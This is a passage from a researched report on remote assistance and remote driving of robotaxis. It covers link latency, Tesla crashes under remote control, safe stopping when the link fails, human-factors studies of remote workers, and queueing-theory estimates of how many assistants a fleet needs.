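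| Zoox | – | 333 ms |
| Aurora | not supplied | not supplied |
| Tesla | not supplied | not supplied |

The most important missing figure is Tesla's, because Tesla is the only company in the table whose staff may drive the vehicle remotely. The other companies' figures are for links used to send advice.

Motional's link takes nearly four times as long to send data from the vehicle to the remote agent as it does in the other direction, probably because video contains much more data than a short instruction. The two delays add up to 380 milliseconds. For the companies that gave a single number, outsiders can calculate the round-trip delay only by assuming that both directions are equally fast.

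The senator's office saw serious risks in the range of these averages. It also noted that the delay for Waymo's overseas staff is two-thirds longer than for its US staff, although Waymo had argued that network infrastructure matters more than distance. If a remote driver were controlling the vehicle at 50 km/h, it would travel another 1.4 metres during the extra 100 milliseconds. The added delay matters much less for a remote assistant, because the ADS keeps monitoring the road and can brake without waiting for the assistant's answer.

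A latency limit for remote driving does not carry over to remote assistance. A remote driver's commands keep the car in its lane and away from the car in front, so a late command can cause a collision. A remote assistant usually answers a question about something that changes slowly, such as which lane the cones have closed, so a delay of a fraction of a second matters little. The office acknowledged that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous latency for remote assistance.

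Latency can still matter in remote assistance, because a proposed path through moving traffic goes out of date faster than an answer to a question about traffic cones. The office also raised the case of a vehicle that needs guidance to get out of danger and cannot stop safely without it. In that case, the companies' assurance that a vehicle can stop safely without help holds only if the vehicle can find a safe place by itself.

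### Tesla's crashes under remote control

Companies must report crashes involving an ADS to NHTSA. Tesla redacted the description of every crash as confidential for most of a year, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes*. Tesla released the descriptions in May 2026, revealing that two of the crashes involved a remote driver.

The first of these crashes happened in Austin in July 2025. A robotaxi had stopped on the right side of a street and was not moving forward, so the safety monitor in the car asked for support. A remote driver took control, turned left across the street, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence at 8 mph. Tesla reported a minor injury that did not need hospital treatment. No passengers were aboard.

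In January 2026, also in Austin, a safety monitor asked for help with navigation. According to the crash narratives collected by Alvarez (2026) in *Tesla's Robotaxi crashes in Austin from July 2025 to March 2026*, the remote driver took over the stationary car, drove straight ahead and hit a temporary barricade at a construction site at about 9 mph. The impact scraped the front left wing and a tyre. Again, the car was carrying the monitor but no passengers.

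The third crash was in Houston in May 2026, in clear weather, with no passenger aboard. A robotaxi had stopped on a dead-end residential road. In Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), a copy of the federal record, Tesla says the car moved onto a grassy slope while a remote operator was assisting it, then struck a hidden tree stump at 2 mph as the operator continued the recovery. The crash damaged property but injured nobody.

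All three speeds were within the 10 mph limit that Tesla described to Senator Markey. The limit makes crashes milder because the energy of an impact grows with the square of the speed, so a car at 10 mph has about a tenth of the energy it has at 50 km/h. But the limit does not help the driver see where the kerb is. Having a monitor in the car did not prevent either of the Austin crashes, though it is unclear from the narratives whether the monitor tried to intervene.

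The count had grown to five by late November, out of 43 robotaxi crashes in the federal data since July 2025, according to *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a newsletter critical of Tesla. In four of the five, the robotaxi had stopped or could not continue before the remote driver took over.

Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a 'Robotaxi' in Houston, NHTSA data shows* notes that every remote intervention in a crash report ended in a collision, a point Loynds (2026) repeats in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*. The same would be true of any driver, since a takeover that goes well does not produce a crash report. Electrek also says that nobody can calculate a crash rate, because Tesla does not disclose how often its operators intervene. Five crashes would be alarming in 100 takeovers but much less so in 10,000, especially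 if most caused only minor damage.

If the rate for remote drivers were known, the fair comparison would be with a person who gets into the same car and drives it out. Comparing remote drivers with an ADS on an ordinary street would be unfair, because they take over cars that are already stuck in dead ends and roadworks.

The reports don't establish why the drivers crashed either. Their narratives include no information on latency, picture quality or camera coverage. At 9 mph, a vehicle travels 1.2 metres during a 300-millisecond delay, which might matter next to a barricade. At 2 mph it travels about 27 centimetres, and the Houston stump was hidden, so poor visibility seems a more likely explanation for that crash than delay.

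Motorhead also searched more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox and found none in which a remote operator was driving. Both companies say they do not use remote driving, so this result cannot show that their staff would drive better than Tesla's.

Tesla reported all five crashes with its ADS "verified engaged", even though a person was driving. In two of them, it did not mark a remote operator in the relevant field, and only the narrative shows that one was involved. An analyst who used only the data fields would wrongly attribute a person's driving to the software.

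### If the link fails

The worst failure in remote driving is losing the connection while the car is moving. Companies can fit modems for several networks, but they cannot guarantee a connection because they do not control the masts or how many other people are using them.

Braking in a straight line is not a good enough response when a remotely driven car loses its connection, as Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) explain in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*. Some of them had earlier simulated this failure on an urban road with another car behind. They varied how hard the first car braked and how quickly the second driver reacted, and found a high probability of a rear-end collision even when the car braked no harder than a person would. BSI Flex 1886, a British standard for remote operation, likewise calls a straight-line stop "unlikely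 to be a low-risk manoeuvre in many driving scenarios" and requires the car to have enough self-driving ability on board to stop more safely.

A robotaxi's ADS may not be able to take over safely when a remote driver loses the connection. Brettin and colleagues give the example of a car that reaches a construction site. Its engineers did not design the ADS to handle roadworks, so it calls a remote driver. If the link fails halfway through the site, the car might hit a worker, or brake as hard as it can and be hit from behind.

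A *teleoperation ODD* is a proposed set of conditions in which a person may drive or guide the vehicle remotely. The vehicle may enter only places where it could still reach a minimal risk condition without any connection. An onboard system built only to bring the vehicle to a safe stop would do this. As the vehicle approached the edge of the teleoperation ODD, the remote driver would hand control back to the ADS if it could take over. Otherwise the vehicle would stop while it could still do so safely.

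The company would therefore have to determine whether the car could stop safely between the cones, with workers nearby, if the link failed at any point in the roadworks. If so, a remote driver could take it through. Otherwise, the car would have to stop before the site or take another route, however strong the signal was.

This would free engineers from proving that a mobile network is reliable. Other researchers have proposed approving each new area for remote driving by mapping where the connection is likely to fail. Brettin and colleagues still find such maps useful for running a good service, but safety would no longer depend on them. The connection would then not need the kind of safety rating that the car industry gives to critical parts. Such a rating would be hard to assign to somebody else's network.

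The stopping system is the difficult part to build, because it has to work in the places that were too hard for the ADS and recognise cones, trenches and people there. Its task is easier in one respect, since it only has to find somewhere to stop, not a way through. It is not yet known how much easier this is, because Brettin and colleagues present a concept with a worked example and have not tested a vehicle. They concede that the proposal rules out using remote driving to extend an ADS's range without limit, and that a vehicle may leave its teleoperation ODD without detecting it. They also suggest that driving outside that ODD might be justified in emergencies, such as rescuing people from a natural disaster.

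Their argument is strongest for remote driving outside the ODD. An ADS can need help inside its ODD, although they argue that it should not. For example, it may be unsure which lane the cones have closed but still be able to avoid the workers and pull over. Much of remote assistance consists of such cases. Speed also affects the danger of a lost link. A car braking at 4 metres per second squared needs about 24 metres to stop from 50 km/h but only 2.5 metres from 10 mph. Tesla's limit therefore removes much of that danger, although the car may still stop in a bad place.

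### Limits on what the remote driver can do

A fixed speed cap is the simplest safeguard. Neumeier and Christian Facchi developed a more flexible method that lowers the vehicle's top speed as the network gets worse, taking into account the distance to the vehicle ahead, the braking distance and any bends. It also plans routes only along roads with a good enough connection.

In the free corridor method, the remote driver has to keep a strip of road ahead clear that is long enough to brake in. If the link fails, the car stops within the strip. This protects against obstacles in front, but not against a car following too closely or a cyclist who swerves into the strip. Brecht and Diermeyer tried to deal with traffic from the side. In their system, the remote operator draws possible paths, and software estimates the risk that other road users will cross them, then slows the vehicle if necessary.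 The system relies on the vehicle's own software to detect those road users and predict their movements.

An onboard collision check can also block a command that would drive the car into something, without waiting for the link. It might have stopped the cars that hit the fence and the barricade, but the narratives mention no automatic braking. A hidden stump would be harder to detect. A remote driver often takes over because the ADS will not move the car, and a check that uses the same sensors and software may block the driver's commands as well. If the driver can switch the check off to get the car out, the car loses this protection when it is closest to an obstacle.

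A *predictive display* helps the driver compensate for delay. The software uses the car's speed and the latest steering commands to draw an outline on the video showing where the car will be when the next command arrives. The driver steers by this outline instead of the outdated picture. This works well for the car's own movement, which follows from commands the software already has, but much less well for a pedestrian who has just changed direction, because the newest picture does not yet show the change.

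### Protecting the link

An attacker who could send commands over the link could steer the car. Encryption keeps outsiders from watching the video, and authentication lets the car reject commands that do not come from the real station. The car also has to reject old commands, because an attacker could record a genuine instruction to accelerate and send it again later.

None of this stops someone from jamming the radio signal. Jamming affects the car in the same way as losing coverage, so the ability to stop safely without a connection protects against both. But this precaution can create a weakness, because if every car in a fleet stops when its link fails, someone who blocks the network can stop them all.

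The senator's office argued that using overseas staff adds to the cybersecurity risk, because foreign laws and standards may apply to them instead of American ones. It did not describe an attack on any company's remote link. What a station is allowed to do matters more than where it is. The ADS may reject bad advice from an intruder at a remote assistance station, but an intruder at a remote driving station has the authority to steer. Encryption and authentication do not prevent this, because the commands come from the legitimate station.

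An intruder at the remote station cannot exceed a limit that the car's own software enforces, such as a 10 mph cap, but could disable one enforced by the station's software. The senator's office reported Tesla's limit but not which computer enforces it.

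## What remote workers can notice, understand and decide

A remote worker would know less about the street than a driver in the vehicle, even if the link were secure and had no delay. In remote assistance, the automated driving system (ADS) also determines which question the worker answers.

Psychologists call what a person knows about a scene as it unfolds *situation awareness*. *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators* (Mutzenich, 2022) uses Mica Endsley's three-level definition: perceiving what is there, understanding what it means and predicting what will happen next. In one of Mutzenich's studies, ten people watched driving videos and described what they saw. One video showed an abandoned refuse truck on the verge, a clue that its driver might be on the road further along. A few participants never mentioned the truck.

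Shi and colleagues describe the remote worker's thinking with a model by Raja Parasuraman and others, who studied how people work with automation. In this model, a person senses something, perceives it and holds it in working memory, makes a decision and then acts. An early error affects every later step, so an assistant who misperceives a scene can reason well and still give a dangerous answer.

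### What the screen leaves out

Remote drivers cannot feel the vehicle move, but this may matter less than expected, at least at low speed. Researchers at the German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology tested whether simulating the vehicle's motion helps a remote driver. According to DLR's *Study on remote driving of vehicles* (2025), it brought no measurable benefit in slow driving. This result is useful to a company that only moves stuck cars at 10 mph (16 km/h), but it is weak evidence about driving at 50 km/h.

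Speed is hard to judge on a screen. One of Mutzenich's participants wrongly believed the car was going much faster than 30 mph on a country road. A remote assistant makes a similar judgement when deciding whether a gap in the traffic is long enough.

Adding cameras does not always help. Mutzenich showed 96 people 16 driving videos, with or without a rear-view picture and with or without sound, and asked questions about each scene. Participants did worse with the rear-view picture. In a different experiment, 52 people watched 360-degree videos and chose how to respond. They answered faster and more accurately with a headset than with a screen. The headset may have helped because it let people look around by turning their heads, while the rear-view picture gave them a second thing to watch, though the two experiments used different tasks.

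### Joining in the middle

When a request arrives, a remote worker with no prior context has to work out the road layout, the other traffic and the reason for the request all at once, whereas a driver who meets a blocked lane has usually seen the queue form.

The British government report *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge* gives response times of 3 to 20 seconds for people inside a vehicle who take back control from the software. Unlike remote workers, these people can look out of the window, so the range is at best a rough guide to remote work.

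The most relevant experiment on remote workers is Reisinger's (2025) simulator study, *Investigating the Time Required by Remote Drivers to get into the Loop*, in which 47 people took over vehicles in city traffic. Reisinger varied how much lead time they had, how complex the scene was and whether the display highlighted information from the vehicle's sensors. Complexity made every measure worse, highlighting improved them, and extra lead time helped most in complex scenes. A single time limit for all requests would therefore be too short for some scenes or needlessly long for others.

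*Situation Awareness in Remote Train Operation* (Schackmann, Dreßler and colleagues, 2026) reports an online experiment with 160 people, 28 of them working train drivers. Each participant received eight takeover requests. After each one, they watched ten seconds of video from a remote train driver's workstation and had to say why the system had requested a takeover. The reason was visible in the first five seconds, in the camera picture, the train data or a notification window. On average, participants identified 5.3 of the eight reasons and correctly answered only about half of the questions about the wider scene.

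Nobody in that experiment had used the workstation before, so a trained remote assistant would probably do better. Still, the participants missed a third of the reasons even though they knew each request had one.

### Slow answers and safe answers

In *The effects of camera perspective and augmentation on performance, situation awareness*, Schrank, Kaas and colleagues (2026) studied a decision much like those remote assistants make. The traffic light at a simulated city junction had failed, and an automated shuttle had stopped and requested help with a left turn. Each of 37 participants watched the oncoming cars, cyclists and pedestrians and pressed a button when the shuttle could go. They did this 24 times, with three camera positions, in clear weather and in fog that cut visibility to 25 metres. In half the trials, the display drew boxes around the road users who had priority.

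| Condition | Collision rate | Distance to nearest oncoming car | Situation awareness (−14 to 46) | Mental workload (1 to 21) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog, no boxes | 0.41 | 18.8 m | 10.6 | 17.6 |
| Fog, with boxes | 0.11 | 26.3 m | 23.9 | 12.5 |
| Clear weather, both displays | 0.11 | 27.0 m | 25.6 | 10.5 |

The boxes almost cancelled out the effect of the fog. They also increased the average decision time from 23.5 to 28.3 seconds, including the wait for a gap. Schrank and colleagues conclude that quick decisions reduce safety, and they advise against giving remote assistants time limits.

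The experiment does not quite establish this. People with boxes could see more, and that alone might have prevented the collisions. The camera results are also evidence against it. In fog without boxes, the collision rate was 0.23 with the raised camera that led to the quickest decisions and 0.65 with the other raised camera, where people took longer. The advice is still sensible for a vehicle that has stopped somewhere safe, but waiting is itself dangerous if the vehicle is blocking a fast lane.

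### Watching while nothing happens

*Vigilance* is the ability to keep noticing rare events over a long period. In Norman Mackworth's laboratory studies of radar watchkeeping in the 1940s, people missed noticeably more signals after the first half-hour. Remote monitoring is a similar job, because most vehicles need no help most of the time. Koopman warns that people who continuously supervise a vehicle from a distance respond more slowly to misbehaving software after long inactivity. Waymo's assistants avoid this problem because they do not watch vehicles between requests.

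One possible remedy is to give the person something else to do. In half of the railway experiment, participants worked on a demanding visual search task between requests. This reduced their odds of spotting the reason for a request by about a third, so a 50% chance would have fallen to about 40%. But they scored about 5 points higher on questions about the whole scene. Schackmann and colleagues suggest that the task kept people alert, but that switching away from it used up the first few seconds, when the reason was on display. A remote worker who has to respond within seconds should therefore not be doing another absorbing task.

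People who monitor vehicles can also intervene too often. In *Do Not Adjust Your Set!* (Bogg and Birrell, 2026), 24 participants monitored three, five, seven or nine simulated vehicles around Coventry in 15-minute sessions. Their only job was to spot stuck vehicles and assign them to somebody else. The longer a vehicle stood still, the more likely they were to step in, whether or not it needed help (correlation 0.83). More than half of the unnecessary interventions came while passengers were getting in or out. Participants said they could not tell how boarding was going, and some asked for a camera inside the vehicle, which would be a cheap fix.

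In the main paper on the experiment, *Overloaded, underloaded or in control* (2025), Bogg and Birrell reported that needless interventions were a particular problem with only three vehicles. Situation awareness was best with five. Too little work can evidently be a problem too, but a 15-minute session ends before the decline that Mackworth measured would begin. A company therefore cannot use these results to decide how long someone can safely watch a fleet.

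### Trusting the machine's suggestion

Parasuraman and Victor Riley, drawing largely on aviation, defined *misuse* as relying on automation when one should question it, and *disuse* as ignoring automation that is right. A remote assistant can do either, but misuse is more likely when the ADS has already proposed an answer and the assistant only has to approve it.

Bogg and Birrell's participants relied heavily on the vehicle's messages. They intervened 92% of the time when a message requested help and held back 94% of the time when it did not. This reliance was not necessarily misuse, because following an accurate message is appropriate. To measure misuse, the researchers would have had to send false messages and count how many participants caught them.

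Bogg and Birrell did test a missing signal. Normally, the border of a vehicle's video turned amber after the vehicle had stood still for 10 seconds, which meant that it had stopped but would probably move again soon. In the last event of each session, one vehicle stayed still and its border did not change. Participants intervened more often in these events, whether or not the vehicle needed help, although Bogg and Birrell had expected them to overlook it. Participants had apparently taken the amber border as a sign that the software understood the situation.

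The missing alert always came at the end of a session, so tiredness or impatience may have added to the effect. But the result fits the rest of the experiment, and it means the same reassurance can discourage people from intervening when a vehicle really is stuck.

A confirmation request narrows the decision even more than a coloured border does. The prompt in the Austin school bus incident directed the remote assistant's attention to the bus. If the danger had been a child on the other pavement, a correct answer to the prompt would not have mentioned the child.

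### Moving from one vehicle to the next

A remote assistant moving from one request to the next has to set aside the first scene and understand a new one. They may wrongly carry over an assumption, such as that a road worker is still waving traffic through, or answer the previous question instead of the new one.

There is less evidence on switching between vehicles than on any of the other problems. In the railway experiment, people switched from a search task to a train, not from one vehicle to another. In *Introducing ROADS*, Colley, Westhauser and colleagues (2025) came closer by giving 23 people up to four simultaneous requests from vehicles at roadworks, but they designed the experiment to compare three ways of guiding a vehicle (planning a path, guiding its trajectory or setting waypoints), not to isolate the effect of switching. In *Experimental Evaluation of Pilot Visual Response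 to Understand Situational Awareness*, Shillig, Tschurtschenthaler and Schulte (2025) asked drone pilots where their aircraft were and timed how quickly their eyes found them as the number of drones grew. Researchers could use the same method with remote assistants, though drones in open airspace pose different problems from cars at a junction.

The German Research Foundation is funding *ICOFIT*, a KIT project on frequent switching between situations, vehicles and kinds of control. It began in September 2026 and runs until August 2029. Waymo expects to have 20,000 vehicles on the road more than a year before the project ends.

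In the meantime, companies can at least avoid combining the jobs that are hardest to do together. Wolf, Krauss and colleagues (2025), in *Control Center Framework for Teleoperation Support of Automated Vehicles on Public Roads*, separate the remote operator, who deals with one vehicle at a time, from the fleet manager, who watches all of them. They cite the argument that one person cannot be aware enough of a single street while also overseeing a fleet, though they allow one person to do both jobs in a very small fleet. They also doubt that a fleet manager knows enough about any one vehicle to order it to stop.

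### Displays, questions and replays

Highlighting has the best experimental support of any countermeasure. Schrank and colleagues replicated their own earlier result with it, and Reisinger found a benefit in remote driving. *User-Centered Development and Evaluation of an Adaptive and Modular Human-Machine Interface* (Schrank, 2026), a dissertation covering several studies, also reports fewer collisions and less mental effort with highlighting, especially in poor visibility, but no major benefit from changing the camera position.

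The junction experiment is not a sound basis for choosing between the two raised camera views, because their labels seem to have been swapped somewhere. It reports the worst result in fog for the view from behind and above the shuttle, but its list of camera positions gives that name to a camera 30 metres up and pointing straight down. That camera could hardly have seen the road through fog with 25 metres of visibility.

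Like the drawing that Waymo's assistants see, the boxes repeat any mistakes in the vehicle's perception. An assistant who has learned to look for boxes may be less likely to notice an unmarked cyclist. The junction experiment measured how much highlighting helps when the software is right, but it had no trials in which a box was missing. Until someone runs such trials, companies won't know how much highlighting hurts when the software is wrong.

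The same applies to requests that direct the person's attention. In the railway experiment, half of the participants heard a simple warning tone, and the others received a request that pointed them to the critical part of the display. The pointed requests more than doubled the odds of finding the reason, which would raise a 50% chance to nearly 70%, and did not reduce awareness of the rest of the scene. They probably help less when they point to the wrong place.

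Bogg and Birrell recommend that a vehicle send a reassuring message when it is working as expected and no message when its confidence is low, because silence makes people look harder. But a broken display is also silent, and a vehicle that makes a mistake with high confidence would still send the reassuring message. A message saying that confidence is low would be safer than silence, as long as people still examine the scene after reading it.

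In confirmation requests, a company could ask about one thing at a time and have the assistant describe what they see before showing them the ADS's interpretation. An assistant cannot answer "What are the lights on the bus doing?" with a careless "no". Such questions would take longer to answer than yes-or-no questions, so they make most sense where a wrong answer could injure someone. Bogg and Birrell did not compare wordings, but a company could do so cheaply with recorded requests.

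A *replay* of the seconds before a request gives the assistant some of the history that a driver would have. Waymo's assistants can already rewind the video. The nearest test is Reisinger's experiment, which was meant to show remote drivers how the traffic had developed before they took over. It suggests that a replay would help most in complicated scenes. The live picture should stay on the screen beside the replay, because the street keeps changing while the assistant watches.

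### A second opinion

Having a second assistant check a high-stakes answer helps most when the two are unlikely to make the same mistakes. If each assistant gets one answer in 100 wrong and their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong only once in 10,000 requests. But if half of each assistant's errors have a shared cause, such as a blurred picture or a confusing prompt, both will be wrong about once in 200 requests, half as often as one assistant alone.

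The second assistant should therefore not see the first assistant's answer and should, if possible, get a different camera view or a differently worded question. These numbers are only an illustration. None of the experiments above tested a second opinion, and none of the seven companies told Senator Markey how often two assistants would disagree.

### Shifts, practice and choosing people

The research offers little guidance on shift length. Shi and colleagues name fatigue monitoring as a possible safeguard but do not test it. The longest sessions described here, at the simulated junction, lasted up to two hours, including questionnaires. An eight-hour night shift with long quiet periods and sudden bursts of requests could produce quite different errors.

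Practice matters for remote driving. Hans and Adamy (2025) found more interventions among drivers with less than 200 km of remote experience. Hans works for Vay, a company that has a direct interest in how its drivers learn and better access to working remote drivers than most university laboratories have.

Experience in a conventional driving job may not carry over to remote work. In the railway experiment, working train drivers were no better than other people at finding the reason for a request. They scored somewhat higher on questions about the whole scene, but the difference was not statistically significant, and with only 28 drivers the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit. The result suggests that experienced drivers still need training on the remote workstation.

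People also differ a lot in what they notice. Among Mutzenich's ten participants, some repeatedly reported speed limits, while others described the road and the trees. One participant said 90% less than another. Part of this difference is in how people talk, but the habits were fairly consistent from one video to the next, so a company might be able to select workers for them. It could show applicants recorded requests and count the hazards they miss. The KIT project will also study individual aptitude, so there may be better evidence on selection by 2029.

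### Overseas staff and local licences

About half of Waymo's remote assistants work in the Philippines. Koopman wants American states to require that any remote operator hold a valid licence for the type of vehicle, preferably with a clean driving record. He also wants operators to have documented training, take regular skill tests and work in a specified jurisdiction, such as the state where the vehicles run. The location requirement is mainly for accountability, but location could also affect competence. Someone who drives on American roads knows from habit that drivers in both directions on an undivided road must stop for a school bus with its stop arm out. Someone from a country without that rule has to learn it and then remember it under pressure.

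Waymo certifies assistants for each type of question they answer. This practice is based on the view that someone who only has to say which lane the cones have closed needs to be good at interpreting cones, and that a test of that skill is more informative than a driving test taken years ago.

The known errors do not support blaming the workers' location. The assistant who gave the wrong answer about the Austin school bus was in Michigan. Koopman himself describes a case from January 2024 in which a Waymo car entered a junction on red after a wrong command from a remote operator. A moped rider with a green light fell and slid, apparently in reaction to the car, but no injuries were reported. A red light means the same almost everywhere, so unfamiliarity with American rules probably did not cause the error. But two cases are far too few to compare the error rates of the two groups.

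A driving licence does not guarantee local knowledge. An assistant in Manila who has handled hundreds of requests at a particular junction in Austin may know it better than a licensed driver from Michigan who has never seen it. Testing assistants on the rules and streets of each service area would address this more directly than requiring a licence.

The stronger argument for requiring a licence is that it ensures some experience of judging traffic from a driver's seat. All 37 participants at the simulated junction had held a licence for at least two years and had driven at least 5,000 km in the previous year, so their results don't show how non-drivers would perform. Until someone tests non-drivers on the same task, a licence is a reasonable minimum for anyone who approves turns or paths through traffic, and requiring one is a small burden.

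Waymo could help settle the argument by giving its American and Philippine assistants the same recorded requests and having reviewers assess the answers without knowing who gave them. If the two groups had equal error rates on each type of question, the objection about competence would be much weaker.

### From the simulator to the control centre

Most of this evidence comes from people playing the role of remote workers. Schrank and colleagues warn that some participants at the simulated junction may have taken risks because nobody could get hurt. Their collision rates don't predict those on real streets, where an ADS would also try to brake for a cyclist regardless of what the assistant had approved. The comparison between displays is more reliable because the same people used both, and neither put anyone in danger.

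The participants were also unlike the people who do the job. Those at the junction were mostly young and keen on technology, and 21 of the 37 had taken part in remote operation studies before. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (2026) had 18 postgraduates and research staff, aged 24 to 35, test a vibrating vest that indicates where hazards are around a ground vehicle or drone. Professionals are hard to recruit because there are so few of them. *Guiding, not Driving* (2025) did recruit 14 experienced people, 12 of whom had operated unmanned ground vehicles, to try an interface for giving a vehicle commands. A group of that size can reveal a confusing button but is too small to measure how often a rare, dangerous error occurs.

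Even tests with real vehicles don't fully reproduce the conditions of remote work. In *Revisiting Direct Control* (2026), participants remotely drove a full-scale vehicle around an obstacle course once with each of three displays, making tight turns between cones. They drove in real daylight, but the course had no moving traffic, and only five participants reported relevant experience.

Simulator studies probably differ most from real remote work in how often difficult decisions arise. A participant at the simulated junction faced one every minute or two and knew that it was a test. A working assistant may answer dozens of easy requests in a row, nearly all with the same answer, before a dangerous one arrives. Simulator studies therefore probably overstate errors from unfamiliar equipment and understate errors from boredom and habit.

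Companies can study those errors without a simulator. Waymo, for example, could check its logs to see whether wrong answers become more common late in a shift, after a long run of identical requests, or just after a worker switches from one city to another.

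## How many vehicles one person can support

Remote assistants' boredom or rush depends largely on how many requests each of them receives. Requests arrive at unpredictable times and take a while to answer, like calls to a call centre, so engineers can estimate how many assistants are needed using *queueing theory*, the mathematics of waiting lines.

### The control centre as a queue

The *arrival rate* is the number of requests that reach the centre each minute. The *handling time* is how long an assistant spends on one request before being free for the next. Multiplying them gives the *load*, the average number of assistants that the requests would keep busy:

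*load = arrival rate × handling time*

If 50 requests arrive each minute and each takes one minute, the load is 50. A centre with 40 assistants would fall further behind every minute. Even 50 would be too few, because requests arrive unevenly and assistants can't save idle time from a quiet minute for a busy one. The *waiting time*, from a request's arrival until an assistant opens it, depends on how many spare assistants the centre has.

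The Erlang C formula gives the probability that a request has to wait at all. Goodall (2024), in *Large-Area Emergency Lockdowns with Automated Driving Systems*, applies it to remote operators. For a load *A* and *N* assistants:

*P(wait) = T / (S + T)*

*S = 1 + A + A²/2! + … + Aᴺ⁻¹/(N − 1)!*

*T = (Aᴺ/N!) × N/(N − A)*

Here *N!* means N × (N − 1) × … × 1. The terms in *S* represent the situations in which at least one assistant is free, and *T* represents those in which all are busy, each in proportion to how often it occurs. As the load *A* approaches the number of assistants *N*, *N − A* shrinks towards zero, *T* grows very large and almost every request has to wait. The average wait for requests that are delayed is the handling time divided by *N − A*.

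The formula assumes that requests arrive independently at a steady average rate, that handling times vary randomly, that any assistant can take any request, and that each request stays in the queue until someone answers it. Waymo's assistants, however, are certified for particular types of question, which makes waits longer than the formula predicts. Its ADS also shortens waits by resolving most requests before an assistant answers.

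The formula also assumes that each assistant handles one request at a time. In the roadworks experiment by Colley and colleagues, participants could handle several requests at once, within limits, and were more satisfied with two than with one. But those participants were alert and rested. Handling two requests together also speeds up the queue only if it takes less than twice as long as handling one.

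### A worked example

Suppose 3,000 vehicles are on the road, 70 assistants are on duty and requests take one minute on average. These are round numbers for illustration, since Waymo has not published its request rate or average handling time.

| Requests per vehicle per hour | Load | Requests that wait | Average wait for those requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 | 0.5% | 3 seconds |
| 1.2 | 60 | 15% | 6 seconds |
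| 1.3 | 65 | 44% | 12 seconds |
| 2.0 | 100 | Nearly all | Keeps growing |

The centre's assistants can answer 70 requests a minute. At one request per vehicle per hour, the centre receives 50 a minute and hardly any wait. If requests rise by 30%, almost half wait, but only for seconds. At two requests per vehicle per hour, 100 arrive each minute, so the backlog grows by 30 a minute. After ten minutes, 300 requests are waiting, and a new one waits over four minutes.

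The delay also continues after the surge ends. If the rate falls back to 50 a minute, the centre can clear only 20 requests a minute from the backlog, which takes another 15 minutes. In practice the queue would grow a little more slowly, because a vehicle already waiting is unlikely to send a second request.

Longer handling times can overload the centre just as more requests can. If each request takes 90 seconds instead of 60, one request per vehicle per hour creates enough work to occupy 75 assistants, so 70 cannot keep up. A difficult scene, a poor picture or a tired assistant could therefore cause a backlog without any increase in requests.

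Waiting times also depend on the size of the centre. A company with 300 vehicles and seven assistants has the same ratio of vehicles to staff, but at one request per vehicle per hour about 32% of its requests would wait, for an average of 30 seconds. A few requests that happen to coincide can occupy everyone in a small centre but are less likely to do so in a large one, so a growing company can give each assistant more vehicles without increasing waiting times.

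### Seventy assistants for 3,000 vehicles

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 assistants on duty for its 3,000 vehicles, or one for every 43. Keeping 70 on duty around the clock takes nearly 300 people working 40 hours a week, not counting cover for holidays and sickness.

Seventy people could not be steering thousands of cars, but the ratio is much weaker evidence about how often the cars need advice. Waymo's fleet was driving more than four million miles a week, or about 400 miles a minute. If a request takes one minute, 70 assistants could answer one for every six miles driven. They could also serve a fleet that sent one request every 600 miles, though most of them would be idle. The website Human Progress nevertheless took the ratio as proof that the system handles the vast majority of driving situations without requesting human input.

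Estimating how many vehicles one person can support requires knowing how often vehicles request help, which all seven companies refused to tell the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. The 70 remote assistance workers also can't all do the same tasks. They include the Event Response Team in the United States, and Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that only this team can move a stopped vehicle. The ratio also counts all 3,000 vehicles, although some are always parked, charging or under repair.

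The ratio is an even poorer measure of safety. A company could reduce its staff by making its ADS request help less often, but its cars would then make more of their mistakes without input from an assistant. Another company might hire more assistants because it sends high-stakes questions to two people, so the first company would look more autonomous even though it might be more dangerous.

Ratios for remote driving are not comparable with Waymo's, because driving occupies a person for as long as the vehicle moves. Madadi, Nadi and colleagues simulated Dutch lorry tours in *An Agent-Based Discrete Event Simulation of Teleoperated Driving in Freight Transport Operations* (2023) and found that a company never needed more than 0.6 remote drivers per lorry to avoid delays, which is fewer than two lorries per driver at the busiest setting. According to Human Progress, Chinese regulators long required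 about one remote safety operator for every three vehicles but have since loosened the rule.

### Supervising freeway merges

*A Data-Informed Analysis of Scalable Supervision for Safety in Autonomous Vehicle Fleets* (Hickert, Yan and Wu, 2024) estimates how many people are needed to supervise driverless vehicles merging on California's freeways. A vehicle merging at speed cannot stop and wait for advice, so a supervisor has to be available before the danger arises.

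The researchers took traffic counts from freeway sensors in Los Angeles, Orange and San Bernardino counties for Wednesday, 1 August 2018. They used these counts to reconstruct the day's traffic in a simulator, second by second, at 1,097 merge points, and treated 25%, 50% or 75% of the vehicles as driverless. A merge needed a supervisor if the driverless vehicle and a vehicle in the lane it was joining could both reach the merge point within five seconds. To be cautious, they calculated how far each vehicle could travel as if it were accelerating as hard as it could.

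The table gives the peak number of supervisors when 75% of vehicles were driverless. "Cooperative" vehicles shared their planned paths and changed lanes, where there was space, to let others in.

| County | Ordinary driverless vehicles | Cooperative vehicles | All merges supervised | One person per vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 67 | 38 | 82 | 15,329 |
| Orange | 59 | 37 | 101 | 10,025 |
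| San Bernardino | 49 | 30 | 111 | 10,171 |

Hickert and colleagues report savings of more than 99% over one person per vehicle. Most of this comes from assuming that vehicles need supervision only at merges. In Los Angeles, supervising every merge would cut the peak number of people needed from 15,329 to 82. Supervising only the merges with a possible conflict reduced it to 67, and cooperation reduced it to 38. The saving therefore depends on how well the vehicles drive everywhere else, which the researchers did not test.

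Peak demand for supervisors was also far above the average. When 25% of vehicles were driverless, Los Angeles needed 32 supervisors at the busiest moment but about eight on average, so a company that staffed for the average would have left many risky merges unsupervised.

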